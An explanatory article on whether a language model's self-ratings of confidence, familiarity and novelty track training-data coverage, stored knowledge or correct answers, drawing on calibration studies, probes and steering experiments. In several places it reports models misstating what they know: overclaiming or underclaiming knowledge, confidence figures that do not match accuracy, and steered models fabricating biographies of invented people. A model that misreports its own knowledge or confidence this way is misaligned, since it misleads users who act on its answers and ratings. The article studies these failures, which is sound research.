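# Can a Language Model's Ratings of Its Own Confidence, Familiarity or Novelty Be Trusted?

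## What the ratings are and why a model cannot look up its training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on very large collections of writing. People ask these models how sure they are of an answer, how well they know a subject, or whether an idea is new. The reply often contains a number, and people act on it.

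Suppose someone has a list of a thousand topics, from the Krebs cycle to the bylaws of medieval glovers' guilds, and asks a model to rate from 1 to 10 how well it knows each one. They plan to let the model write unaided about every topic it rates 7 or higher, and to pay a researcher to look up the rest. The model returns all thousand ratings within minutes, but none of them has a source. A 7 for glovers' guilds could reflect many books of legal history in the training data or one passing mention.

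In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can name the author of an anonymous text. They suspected that success depended on how much of an author's writing was in a model's training data, but they could not search the training data of the leading models. Instead, they asked each model to rate its familiarity with a name or username from 0 to 3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon named the right author for only 1 to 4% of texts by people they had rated 0, compared with 58 to 61% of texts by people they had rated 3. Such ratings can therefore be informative, but how informative they are depends on what they are supposed to measure.

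### Three kinds of rating

Stated confidence is the probability, or a label such as "fairly sure", that a model gives for a particular answer being right. For example, a model asked when Portugal joined NATO might reply "1949, 90% sure". That 90% can't be true or false for a single answer, because it allows for some wrong answers. It can only be checked over many answers rated 90%, about nine in ten of which should be right.

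A model gives a familiarity rating before it sees any question, and the rating applies to a whole topic or entity. This is what the person with the thousand topics asked for, but it is much less clear what would make a 7 true. It could refer to coverage, meaning how much text on the topic the training data contained. It could refer to stored knowledge, meaning what the model can produce without search or supplied documents. Or it could refer to the share of questions on the topic that the model would get right. These can differ for the same topic, as several experiments below show, and the scale has no units, so a 7 can't be judged right or wrong until someone picks one of them. At a minimum, topics rated 8 should do better on the chosen measure than topics rated 4.

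A novelty rating estimates how new an idea is, either to the model or to the world. An idea is new to the model only if nothing much like it appeared in training, and new to the world only if nobody has published it, before or after the training data ends. A model may rate an old idea as new because it was not trained on the earlier paper.

### What training leaves in the weights

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and code that uses them to turn any stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token. At the start, the weights and the predictions are close to random. The training program feeds in a passage, say "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and compares the model's probabilities with the word that came next in the text. It then shifts the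 weights very slightly to make "Ouagadougou" more likely. The datasets behind ChatGPT contain "trillions of tokens", according to OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, so the program makes an enormous number of these corrections. The developer ships the final weights without the training text, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* states that the models do not keep copies of it.

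Every training passage adjusts the same numbers in the model, and the adjustments add up. The model keeps no record of which passage caused which adjustment, or of how many times a name appeared. Similarly, a bank balance reflects every deposit and withdrawal but doesn't show how many deposits were made. A search engine, by contrast, is built for lookup, so it keeps an index of where each word occurs.

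*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested how well a model's weights reflect the number of times a sentence occurs in its training data. It used two families of models, OLMo-2 and Pythia, whose developers published the training text. A public index of both collections can count the exact occurrences of any sentence in about thirty milliseconds, and Nik Khah used it to count 747 sentences from the middle of six novels. The two collections differ a lot. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in the OLMo-2 data and about ten times in Pythia's. Nik Khah then ran each sentence through a model from each family to see whether the family with more copies in its data also gave the sentence a higher probability. There was only a slight tendency in that direction. When sentences were compared only within the same book, the rank correlation was −0.08 for models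 of about 7 billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect relation and 0 none. That accounts for under 1% of the variation. The relation looked stronger above roughly a thousand copies, but those sentences were famous and common in both collections, so the test could no longer separate exposure from fame. The index therefore provides the exposure count, which is the number of times a string occurs in a searchable corpus, while the weights retain at most a faint trace of it.

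A model can still learn something that works a little like a count of its training documents. Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, trained small models on the diaries of invented people, each with between one and eight entries, and then asked for all of one person's entries in order. The smaller models produced a seemingly random number of entries. Larger ones, given enough training examples, tended to stop at the right number. But the training set included worked answers for 90% of the diarists, so the models had practised this exact task, on short documents with a fixed template. The result doesn't show that a model can estimate how much text about glovers' guilds appeared among trillions of training tokens.

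A language model produces a rating the same way it produces any other text. It computes probabilities for the next token, given the request and the name of the topic, and the software picks one. The model does not search its training data to do this, and a web search tool, if it has one, searches the web, not the training corpus. The software's pick usually involves chance, so the same topic can get a 6 on one run and an 8 on the next. Desai and colleagues averaged the ratings from two separate calls for each name.

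The rating still isn't random. The model computes it with the same weights that hold whatever it retained about the topic, and may be able to draw on that information. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) found internal signals that separate real entities from fabricated ones before the model answers. But the weights also reflect a great deal of writing in which people and assistants describe what they know, and the model can produce a plausible number from that alone.

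Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that models sometimes claim knowledge they lack and sometimes deny knowledge they have. One of Lindsey's conditions for taking a self-description seriously is grounding, which means that the description would change if the internal state were different. Even an accurate description can fail this condition, since a model may correctly call itself "a transformer-based language model" only because training taught it the phrase.

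Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what they did. The correlation was 0.24 when they saw the exact test items, and 0.28 when they were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. These results do not directly apply to familiarity ratings, which concern a model's knowledge rather than its behaviour, but they do show that a fluent first-person statement may contain very little information about the particular model that produced it.

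### Why outsiders cannot count either

The training text of most leading models is not public, so the person with the thousand topics cannot skip the ratings and count how often each topic appears. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose the size of their training data, its mix of languages and its mix of subject areas, whether any third party has access to it, and whether outsiders could reproduce it. The average score was 15%. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored zero on all five points, while IBM scored on every one, so the secrecy is at least partly a choice.

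Disclosure laws have changed this little. California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act also requires a summary. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the early disclosures as broad and vague. OpenAI's summary lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. That list is too general for anyone to estimate how well the training data covers even one topic. The remaining options are the model's own rating or a popularity proxy, which is a public measure, such as page views, that stands in for coverage.

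### From coverage to report

How much a model's training data covers a topic affects what the model knows about it, and that knowledge affects its answers. But a model can fail to learn material that its training data covers, and it can answer wrongly about something it has learned. The model's rating is another output of the same system, and it may track the answers, the knowledge, the coverage or none of them.

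Models recall facts more reliably when the facts occur often in the training text, as *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found, but a single occurrence may have almost no effect. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a late stage of the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and swapped in one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. They compared the result with the released model, which had trained on the same data except for the swaps. New documents inserted once became slightly more predictable on average, but were hard to identify individually. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the main measure caught 3.8% of the seen ones, and the best refinement caught 31%. For documents inserted early in the run, at most about a fifth of the peak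 effect survived to the end of that stage. A model is also far from being able to recall a document that has only become slightly more predictable, so the glovers' bylaws could have been in the training data without the model being able to recall them.

A model's ability to recite a passage also doesn't prove that the passage was in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), researchers deleted a set of passages from a model's training data and retrained it from scratch. The new model still completed 40% of them word for word, though similar text may have remained in the data because the deletion worked by matching strings.

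A model can know something and still answer wrongly because it reasoned too little. Many current models generate reasoning before they answer, and users can set how much. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 to identify Reddit users from their comments. On 19 accounts that it had rated a little familiar, it was right 8% of the time at low effort and 44% at maximum effort. The weights were identical in both runs, so the model already had much of the knowledge that was missing from its low-effort answers. On very familiar accounts, it was right about 90% of the time regardless of effort. Nineteen accounts is a small sample, but the other two models tested also gained the most, or nearly the most, on accounts they knew only a little.

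A model's familiarity rating can reflect a name's reputation rather than how much the model knows about it. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) repeatedly asked models which of two names they recognised better and built a ranking from each model's replies. Each ranking had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely known the names were across all the models tested, but about zero with the model's own record on the names it demonstrably knew. A famous guild could therefore get a 9 and an obscure one a 4 even if the model answers questions about both equally well.

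### Calibration and discrimination

Ratings can be good or bad in two separate ways. They can match how often something happens, and they can distinguish the cases where it happens from those where it doesn't. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. One forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. Her numbers match the frequency of rain exactly, but they are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster gives a 90% chance on each of the 30 wet days and 60% on each of the 70 dry days. His numbers are badly off, because it never rained on a 60% day, but they separate the wet days from the dry ones perfectly, so anyone who notices the pattern can use them to predict rain.

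The first forecaster has calibration, which means that her stated probabilities match how often the event happens. Her colleague has discrimination, which means that his forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, even if the stated probabilities are inaccurate. For a language model, the equivalent is separating right answers from wrong ones. Poor calibration is easier to correct, because a record of past forecasts is enough to convert the stated probabilities into accurate ones. If a forecaster gives the same number every day, no conversion can separate the wet days from the dry ones.

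A familiarity rating from 1 to 10 is not a probability, so its calibration can't be judged until someone matches each rating to a probability, for example by measuring how often the model is right about topics it rates 7. Its discrimination, or how well the ratings separate topics the model gets right from those it gets wrong, can be tested without this step.

Real ratings mix the two faults. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 understated its accuracy when naming who wrote recent public texts. Its stated confidence averaged 17%, but 27% of its answers were right. The quarter of its answers with a confidence of 25% or more were right 87% of the time, which implies about 7% for the others. Someone who took "25% sure" at face value would have thrown away most of the correct answers. Taking ratings at face value would have led to the opposite mistake with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an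 open model in the same study, which reported the highest average confidence but performed very poorly. About 5% of its answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 80%, compared with 0.3% for Fable 5.2. A cut-off that works for one model, whether 25% or 7 out of 10, may therefore not work for another.

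## Choosing the target: training coverage, stored knowledge or correct answers

The person with the thousand topics has to decide what a rating of 7 should predict before anyone can check it. Suppose the training data contained forty books on medieval guilds, and the model can produce a dozen true facts about glove makers but gets only three out of ten of this person's questions right. A 7 would then fairly reflect how well the training data covered guilds, but it would be a very poor forecast of the model's accuracy on those questions.

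Each target needs its own measurement. Measuring coverage requires searching the training text, which only the developer can do for most leading models. Measuring stored knowledge requires getting the model to produce everything it can about the topic and then checking it. Measuring correct answers requires a set of questions with known answers.

### Why a rating cannot pin down coverage

A model's rating depends on its weights, the prompt and random token selection. The training text can affect the rating only through the weights, so if two collections of text produced the same weights, the model would give the same ratings with the same probabilities. If one collection contained twice as much about glovers' guilds as the other, the rating could not accurately measure coverage for both.

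Such a pair is easy to construct. One collection contains every document once, and the training program runs over it twice. The other contains every document twice, ordered so that one run presents the same sequence of documents. The program makes the same adjustments in both cases, so the final weights are identical, but every exposure count in the second collection is twice as high.

File sizes suggest that less artificial pairs exist too. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) indexed the whole training collection of OLMo 3, an open model family. The collection is about 27 terabytes. The 7-billion-parameter version of the model takes up about 14 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, roughly 1/1,900 of the collection's size. There are far more possible 27-terabyte collections than possible 14-gigabyte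 files, so many different collections must lead to the same weights.

This argument only rules out a rating that is exact for every possible collection, so a rough rating may still be possible. A collection with ten thousand articles on the Krebs cycle and a collection with none would almost certainly produce different weights, and a model's ratings might reflect a difference that large. Experiments would be needed to find out how large the difference has to be.

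Models trained on different collections of text can produce the same output. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, researchers removed only exact copies of passages from the training data, and the retrained model could still complete 40% of them. When they deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1%. Many of the passages it could still complete were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers also searched the original data for a random selection of the surviving passages and found near-duplicates of each one.

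In the reverse experiment, they took texts too recent for the models to have trained on and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, for example by replacing about half the tokens with random ones. After a little training on these copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one of the originals word for word. A search of the training text would find no matches for that original. Someone who saw only the output could not tell whether the model had trained on intact or damaged copies.

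### What counts would make possible

Exact counts would let a researcher estimate how often new mentions will be of facts missing from a sample, which a model cannot calculate from its weights. Suppose the researcher draws 10,000 mentions of facts at random from writing about guilds, and 2,000 of them are of facts that occur only once in the sample. The Good–Turing estimate is that 2,000 / 10,000, or 20%, of further mentions will be of facts the sample missed.

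We can see why by setting aside one of the 10,000 mentions at random. There is a 20% chance that its fact appears nowhere in the other 9,999, because 20% of the mentions are of facts that occurred only once. A newly drawn mention is compared with 10,000 mentions instead of 9,999, which makes almost no difference, so the chance that its fact is new is also about 20%.

The estimate can differ widely between topics with the same amount of text. If 10,000 mentions cover the same fifty facts, the estimate is near zero, because further reading would turn up almost nothing new. Another topic with 10,000 mentions could have 6,000 facts that occur once, and most further mentions would be of new facts. To distinguish these topics, a model would need a count of the facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. It has no such count, and single mentions leave the faintest traces.

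Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the estimate to study how often models make up facts. They write MF for the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, n. The estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, which is one percentage point for n = 10,000, before constants and a slowly growing factor. They then proved that, for at least 99% of possible training samples,

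hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 × (number of true facts ÷ number of possible false ones) − 7/√n.

Miscalibration here means the gap between the probabilities the model gives to pieces of information and how often such pieces occur in natural text. In the guild example, MF is 0.20 and 7/√n is 0.07. If possible falsehoods vastly outnumber the true facts, the term with 300 is close to zero, and a perfectly calibrated model would make up facts at least 13% of the time.

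The proof assumes an idealised setting in which the training examples are independent draws from one source and contain no errors, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, like what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, so no rule could predict the ones missing from the training data. The proof doesn't imply that a model must get arithmetic wrong or make up the titles of books that many documents mention. Kalai and Vempala also say that later training can reduce made-up facts but worsen calibration. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports such a reduction from deliberately shifting probability towards well-learned facts.

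Even if someone had the counts, the estimate would apply only to further mentions in the same kind of writing, and people's questions are not a random sample of what writers mention. A historian who asks only about obscure guilds will encounter gaps far more than 20% of the time.

### Counting copies in an open corpus

For models with public training text, a program called infini-gram provides exposure counts. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the program only has to find the first and last to count them. The sentence counts by Nik Khah in the previous section came from this index.

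The counts are exact for a given string, but they understate the model's exposure to its content. A reprint with a curly quotation mark or a different line break counts as a different string, so a typical 140-word paragraph returns zero even when the corpus contains many copies of the book. Nik Khah therefore used sentences of 10 to 16 words. Failed queries also return zero, so each batch began with a line that is certainly in the corpus, "It is a truth universally acknowledged", to check that queries were working.

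Names are harder to count than sentences. The string "us" can refer to the United States, but it usually doesn't. Mozafari and colleagues had another model remove such ambiguous names before counting. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a small training corpus with about 400 million mentions of 7.3 million entities marked, including references that don't repeat the name. A topic like the bylaws of glovers' guilds has no single name, so somebody would have to decide which passages are about it.

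Nik Khah compares OLMo-2 models with Pythia models of similar size. For each sentence, the comparison takes the difference between the two models' losses and compares it with the difference between the logarithms of their exposure counts. A model's loss is higher when it assigns the sentence a lower probability. Because both models are scored on the same sentence, subtracting the losses largely cancels out the sentence's general difficulty.

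The within-book correlation was weak for the two models with about 7 billion parameters (−0.084) and weaker still for the two with about 13 billion (−0.065). When Nik Khah randomly shuffled the losses within each book, a correlation at least as strong as the observed one came up 1.6% of the time for the smaller pair and 6.7% for the larger. The correlation is probably real at 7 billion parameters, but the evidence at 13 billion is weaker.

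Comparing whole novels would have given a very different impression, because the correlation across the six books was −0.94 for the smaller models and −0.49 for the larger. But one model family may handle Melville's prose better than the other does, for reasons unrelated to copies. Memorisation normally increases with model size, whereas this correlation was weaker for the larger models, which suggests a difference in style, though six books are too few to settle it.

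Nik Khah also tested whether a 1-billion-parameter model's loss could separate sentences in its training data from sentences outside it. Most of the outside sentences were training sentences with one word changed. The test was scored by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random training sentence has a lower loss than a random outside sentence, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.60 for ordinary sentences, and it was no higher for those with several hundred copies in the training data than for those with a few. It was 0.83 for twelve famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies.

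The higher score could reflect the lines' fame rather than the number of copies. With only twelve lines, the plausible range is 0.65 to 0.98. The score rose to 0.94 when plain modern sentences replaced the altered lines, even with the same model and famous lines.

Another result does suggest that the number of copies matters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the advantage of an original sentence over its altered version grew with the number of copies (correlation 0.21). The smaller models showed no such relation. All the models were trained on the same famous lines, so fame alone does not explain why only the largest showed it. Current leading models are probably much larger and may retain more, but outsiders can't check this.

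The traces are easier to find for names, which can occur in millions of different sentences. Mozafari and colleagues asked two OLMo 3 models how popular 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products were. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, scored them from 0 to 1,000, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the exposure counts. When it instead chose the more popular of two names, a ranking built from its choices had a correlation of 0.80.

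Those figures are inflated because the researchers kept only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned entities of each type. With the middle missing, a model gets most of the order right just by separating famous names from obscure ones. Among the least mentioned entities, the correlations were only 0.24 for the scores and 0.31 for the choices. A model's answers can therefore roughly track exposure, but they are least reliable for obscure topics, where someone deciding what to look up needs them most. The researchers also asked about each entity's popularity in the world, not about how well the model knew the name.

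### Planting documents

Researchers can also know coverage exactly by writing new documents and training a model on them, as Prato and colleagues did with their invented diaries. None of the diarists was famous, so fame could not explain the results.

The experiment showed that the same coverage can produce very different stored knowledge. In one version, each diary entry was a separate training document. In another, all of a person's entries were in one document, and every model recalled them better. The smallest Flan-T5 model got only 13% of its answers completely right when it trained on the separate entries of 32,000 diarists, but all the Flan-T5 models were nearly perfect when each person's entries were together. Both versions contained the same information, but models were worse at combining it from several documents.

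Earlier training also mattered. After training on the diaries, the smallest Pythia model answered 22% of questions correctly if it had started from its published weights and 46% if it had started from random ones. So two models can train on the same diaries and still differ in what they can recall.

Planted documents work well for studying how coverage affects a model, but they cannot be used to measure how much text about glovers' guilds was in an existing model's training data. They also require access to the weights or the training run.

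### Using popularity in place of coverage

When researchers can't search or add to the training data, they usually use a topic's popularity as a proxy for how well the data covers it. Mallen and colleagues helped establish Wikipedia page views as a proxy in 2023, and Kandpal and colleagues studied how models handle rare facts the same year. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use page views this way.

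Several later papers checked such proxies against counts in text, with results ranging from very good to nearly useless. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a popularity score for 525 concepts with their frequency in the Pile, the corpus behind Pythia. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of facts about an entity in Wikidata, a public database, with its mentions in Dolma, the corpus behind an earlier OLMo model. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) compared page views with mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles.

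| Proxy | What it should track | Items | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity score | Mentions in the Pile | 525 concepts | 0.81 | *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* |
| Page views | Mentions in OLMo 3's training data | The most and least mentioned entities together | 0.76 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| Page views | Mentions in OLMo 3's training data | The most mentioned entities only | 0.41 | Mozafari and colleagues |
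| Page views | Mentions in OLMo 3's training data | The least mentioned entities only | 0.10 | Mozafari and colleagues |
| Page views | Mentions in Wikipedia articles | Entities in a database of facts | 0.35 | *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* |
| Wikidata facts | Mentions in Dolma | Entities in a large extract of Wikidata | 0.26 | He and colleagues |

Much of this spread probably comes from the choice of items. Any reasonable proxy can separate Paris from a hamlet, so correlations are higher for lists with many extreme cases than for lists of obscure entities. Ambiguous names may also lower some correlations, since He and colleagues added up every match for every name an entity has.

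For the thousand topics, page views could show that the Krebs cycle is far better covered than glovers' guilds, though they would barely help rank two obscure guilds. Among obscure topics, the larger OLMo model's choices did better than page views, with a correlation of 0.31 against 0.10, so a model's judgment may be the better measure of coverage there. But a correlation of 0.31 is still too weak to support decisions about single topics.

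### Measuring what a model has stored

One way to measure stored knowledge is to ask a model for everything it knows about a subject. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) did this in *Beyond Questions* with 20 models and 500 randomly chosen subjects from Wikipedia. They split each reply into single facts and had another model compare these with reference facts from Wikipedia and up to 20 web documents per subject. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that the references supported, and recall, the share of reference facts that the model produced.

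No model produced more than 35% of the reference facts. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the most, but the references supported only 64% of its statements. They supported 93% of the statements from OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano, which produced only 9% of the reference facts. Which of the two has more stored knowledge depends on how much a wrong statement should count against a model.

The results also depend on how readily a model answers. With the same weights, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17% of the reference facts at low reasoning effort and 31% at high effort. It returned nothing for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort, compared with 15 at high effort. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, and Giordano and Razniewski suspect safety training was the cause. A model's output is therefore only a lower bound on what it has stored. The recall figures also depend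 on the references, since a collection of 20 documents contained only about 55% of the information in a collection of 50.

Researchers can try to overcome this problem with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used one on OLMo 2, which they tested with four-option questions about entities whose names occur exactly once in its training text. Their main finding is that models encode these rare facts with 84% separability but express them only 54% of the time.

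The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. The 84% is the average probability that the probe gave to correct answers, not the share of cases the probe got right. It doesn't show how highly the probe rated wrong answers.

A second probe in the same study allows a fairer comparison, because it had to pick one of the four options. It was right for 76% of the rare facts, so the gap between the probe and the model's answers was about 22 percentage points instead of 30. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap was 11 points, with 79% for the probe and 68% for the model's answers.

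Even these gaps may overstate what the models had stored. With the smaller model, the second probe also picked the right option for 53% of questions about events after the model's release. The model could not have stored those events, so the probe probably used other clues, such as how plausible an option sounds. Given these results, models probably store some facts they fail to express, but we can't reliably tell how many.

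### Measuring correct answers

The share of correct answers is the easiest of the three targets to define, as long as the user also fixes the questions and the settings. Small changes in a question's wording can change the share a lot. He and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model about 1,005 real married couples in which one name was very common in the training text and the other was rare. The model confirmed the marriage for 71% of the couples when the question began with the common name and for 45% when it began with the rare one. The fact and the training data were the same both times. When both names were common, the order made almost no difference.

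Coverage is a useful but incomplete guide to correct answers. In *LUMOS*, the 32-billion-parameter model correctly answered 80 to 83% of questions from its training documents. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted answers from Meta's open model Llama 3 8B by the page views of their subjects. At least 94% of answers were wrong in the least viewed group, and 48% were still wrong in the most viewed group.

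Ye and colleagues also asked models whether the answers they had given were correct, which is close to what a user wants from a confidence rating. Their summary reports that the models' judgments were right 83% of the time on content seen in training and 49% of the time on unseen content, which is about as good as a coin flip. This would suggest that a model's ability to judge its own answers depends on whether it trained on the material.

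The detailed results do not support such a simple conclusion. With ordinary prompts, the 83% comes from the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 53 to 55% on unseen content, and the 49% comes from the 13-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion model produced both figures itself when it reasoned step by step before answering, so the drop is not only because the figures come from different models. But the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, did better on unseen questions, judging 61 to 66% of them correctly, compared with 28 to 34% of seen ones.

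The smallest model's results are close to what it would get by calling nearly every answer incorrect, although Ye and colleagues describe it as overconfident. That strategy does badly on seen questions, where most answers are right, and well on unseen ones, where most are wrong.

The largest model's results also look different when compared with those of a fixed strategy. It answered 83% of the seen academic questions correctly, so it could have scored 83% by calling every answer correct. The table compares its verdicts under ordinary prompts with the better of two fixed strategies, always saying "correct" or always saying "incorrect".

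| Questions for the 32-billion-parameter model | Answers right | Verdicts right | Better fixed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, academic | 83.0% | 83.8% | 83.0% |
| Seen, web | 80.2% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| Unseen, news quiz, filtered | 43.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% |
| Unseen, current events, filtered | 43.8% | 53.5% | 56.2% |
| Unseen, news quiz, unfiltered | 41.8% | 66.9% | 58.2% |
| Unseen, current events, unfiltered | 60.5% | 64.3% | 60.5% |

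The 49% comes from the filtered questions. Ye and colleagues wanted to exclude anything the models could already know, so they first asked each of the three models every question 11 times without answer options, and dropped any question that any model got right even once. This removes accidental overlap with the training data, but as they acknowledge, it also selects questions that these particular models get wrong.

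The model's verdicts beat the fixed strategy by 4 to 9 percentage points on the unfiltered questions, but did no better than it on the seen questions. So the higher score on seen questions mostly reflects how often the answers were right, and the study gives little evidence that the model judges itself better on material from its training data.

### Which target to choose

Training coverage is the right target for questions about the training data, such as whether it included a benchmark's answers or a particular author's books. A model's rating is weak evidence on these questions. If the corpus is open, it is better to count how often the text appears, allowing for reworded copies. If the corpus is closed, a rating or a measure of a subject's popularity can separate well-covered subjects from obscure ones, but neither can show that a particular text was in the data.

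Stored knowledge matters when someone is deciding how to fix a model's wrong answers. More reasoning or a different prompt may be enough if either lets the model produce the missing facts. If the model can't produce them under any conditions, it probably needs a search tool or supplied documents. Repeated attempts under different settings are a better guide to which case applies than a single rating.

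For most other purposes, the target should be correct answers. A mistake about glovers' guilds harms the user equally whether the training data lacked the fact, the model failed to learn it, or the model had stored it and still answered wrongly. Testing the answers detects mistakes from all three causes, and it works on models whose weights and training data are secret. The main drawback is that the results apply only to similar questions and settings, so the user has to test again after switching models or changing the reasoning effort.

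The person with the thousand topics wants the model to write articles unaided, so a draft written with the same model, prompt and reasoning effort as the final articles may be a better test than short quiz questions. The target would be the share of the draft's factual statements that a fact-checker confirms. The draft should also cover the points the article needs, because a model could otherwise score well by saying very little. The person could then check whether topics rated 7 or higher produce better drafts than topics rated 4.

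## What a model draws on when it rates itself

A rating can only predict correct answers, or any other target, if the model uses relevant information to produce it. A model may contain that information without using it in the rating. Similarly, Ye and colleagues used probes to find facts that the models' own answers missed.

Researchers look for such gaps by following a request through the model. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which dozens of layers update in turn. A layer can bring in information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. After the last layer, the activations at the final token determine the probabilities for the next one. A probe that reads activations can show that they contain some information, but researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes to find out whether it depends on that information.

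### Signals for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if a model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, with only a few active at a time. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types of entity. The clearest known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan", and the clearest unknown-name feature to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers, well before the model produces any output.

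Ferrando and colleagues then tried steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. The chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model normally refused some questions about unknown entities. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, it refused nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it made up facts about an invented player called Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. Two larger models showed similar but weaker effects.

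They had found these features in the base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Assistant training therefore probably linked refusals to a signal that was already there.

To rate familiarity from 1 to 10, a model needs a feature that tracks degrees of familiarity, not just one that separates known from unknown names. Brzezinka tested twelve models for such degrees, using 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, split into ten equal groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones with plausible Polish names. The models came from four families: Bielik and PLLuM, which had extra training on Polish text, and Gemma-4 and Qwen3, which are general multilingual models.

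Each model received a one-sentence question in Polish, such as "Who is X?" A probe read the activations at the last token of the question, before the model began to answer. Brzezinka trained the probe to distinguish invented names from names in the three most viewed groups, then checked whether its scores also rose with page views among the real entities.

| Family | Models | Correlation of probe score with page views | AUC for real against invented names (largest model) | Answers refused, real names | Answers refused, invented names |
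|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | 4 | 0.35 to 0.57 | 0.93 | 0% | 0% |
| PLLuM | 3 | 0.28 to 0.36 | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen3 | 3 | 0 to 0.11 | 0.86 | 0% | 0% |

The probe separated real from invented names well in every family, although spelling may account for part of this. A classifier given only the letters of each name reached an AUC of 0.79.

Among real names, the probe's scores correlated with page views in the Polish-adapted families but hardly at all in the other two. Polish training seems to matter more than size, because the correlation stayed near zero in Qwen3 from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In a more direct comparison, further training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo to 0.28 in the 12-billion-parameter PLLuM model built from it. A general model may therefore contain a signal that an invented writer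 is unfamiliar, but that signal would be almost no help in ranking real writers, which is mostly what the person with the thousand topics needs to do.

### Familiarity and the decision to refuse

Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 each gave 1,600 answers and never refused, even when the names were invented. The largest Bielik model was correct 6% of the time for the least viewed entities and 68% of the time for the most viewed. Its activations reflected much of this difference, but it still answered every question.

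Gemma-4 did refuse, but its refusals depended on the type of question as well as on familiarity. It refused 52 to 64% of questions about real people and 3% of those about real cities, which Brzezinka interprets as caution about biographies. Its refusals therefore separated real from invented names far less well than the probe did.

Brzezinka then tested steering on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model, using three groups of 42 athletes: well known, obscure and invented. The steering pattern was the average difference in activations between the well-known athletes and the other two groups. Shifting the model's activations towards "unfamiliar" for the well-known athletes raised the refusal rate from 0.24 to 1.00. Shifting them towards "familiar" for the obscure and invented athletes lowered it from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model fluently made up biographies for them. Random patterns of the same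 strength produced garbled text and no refusals.

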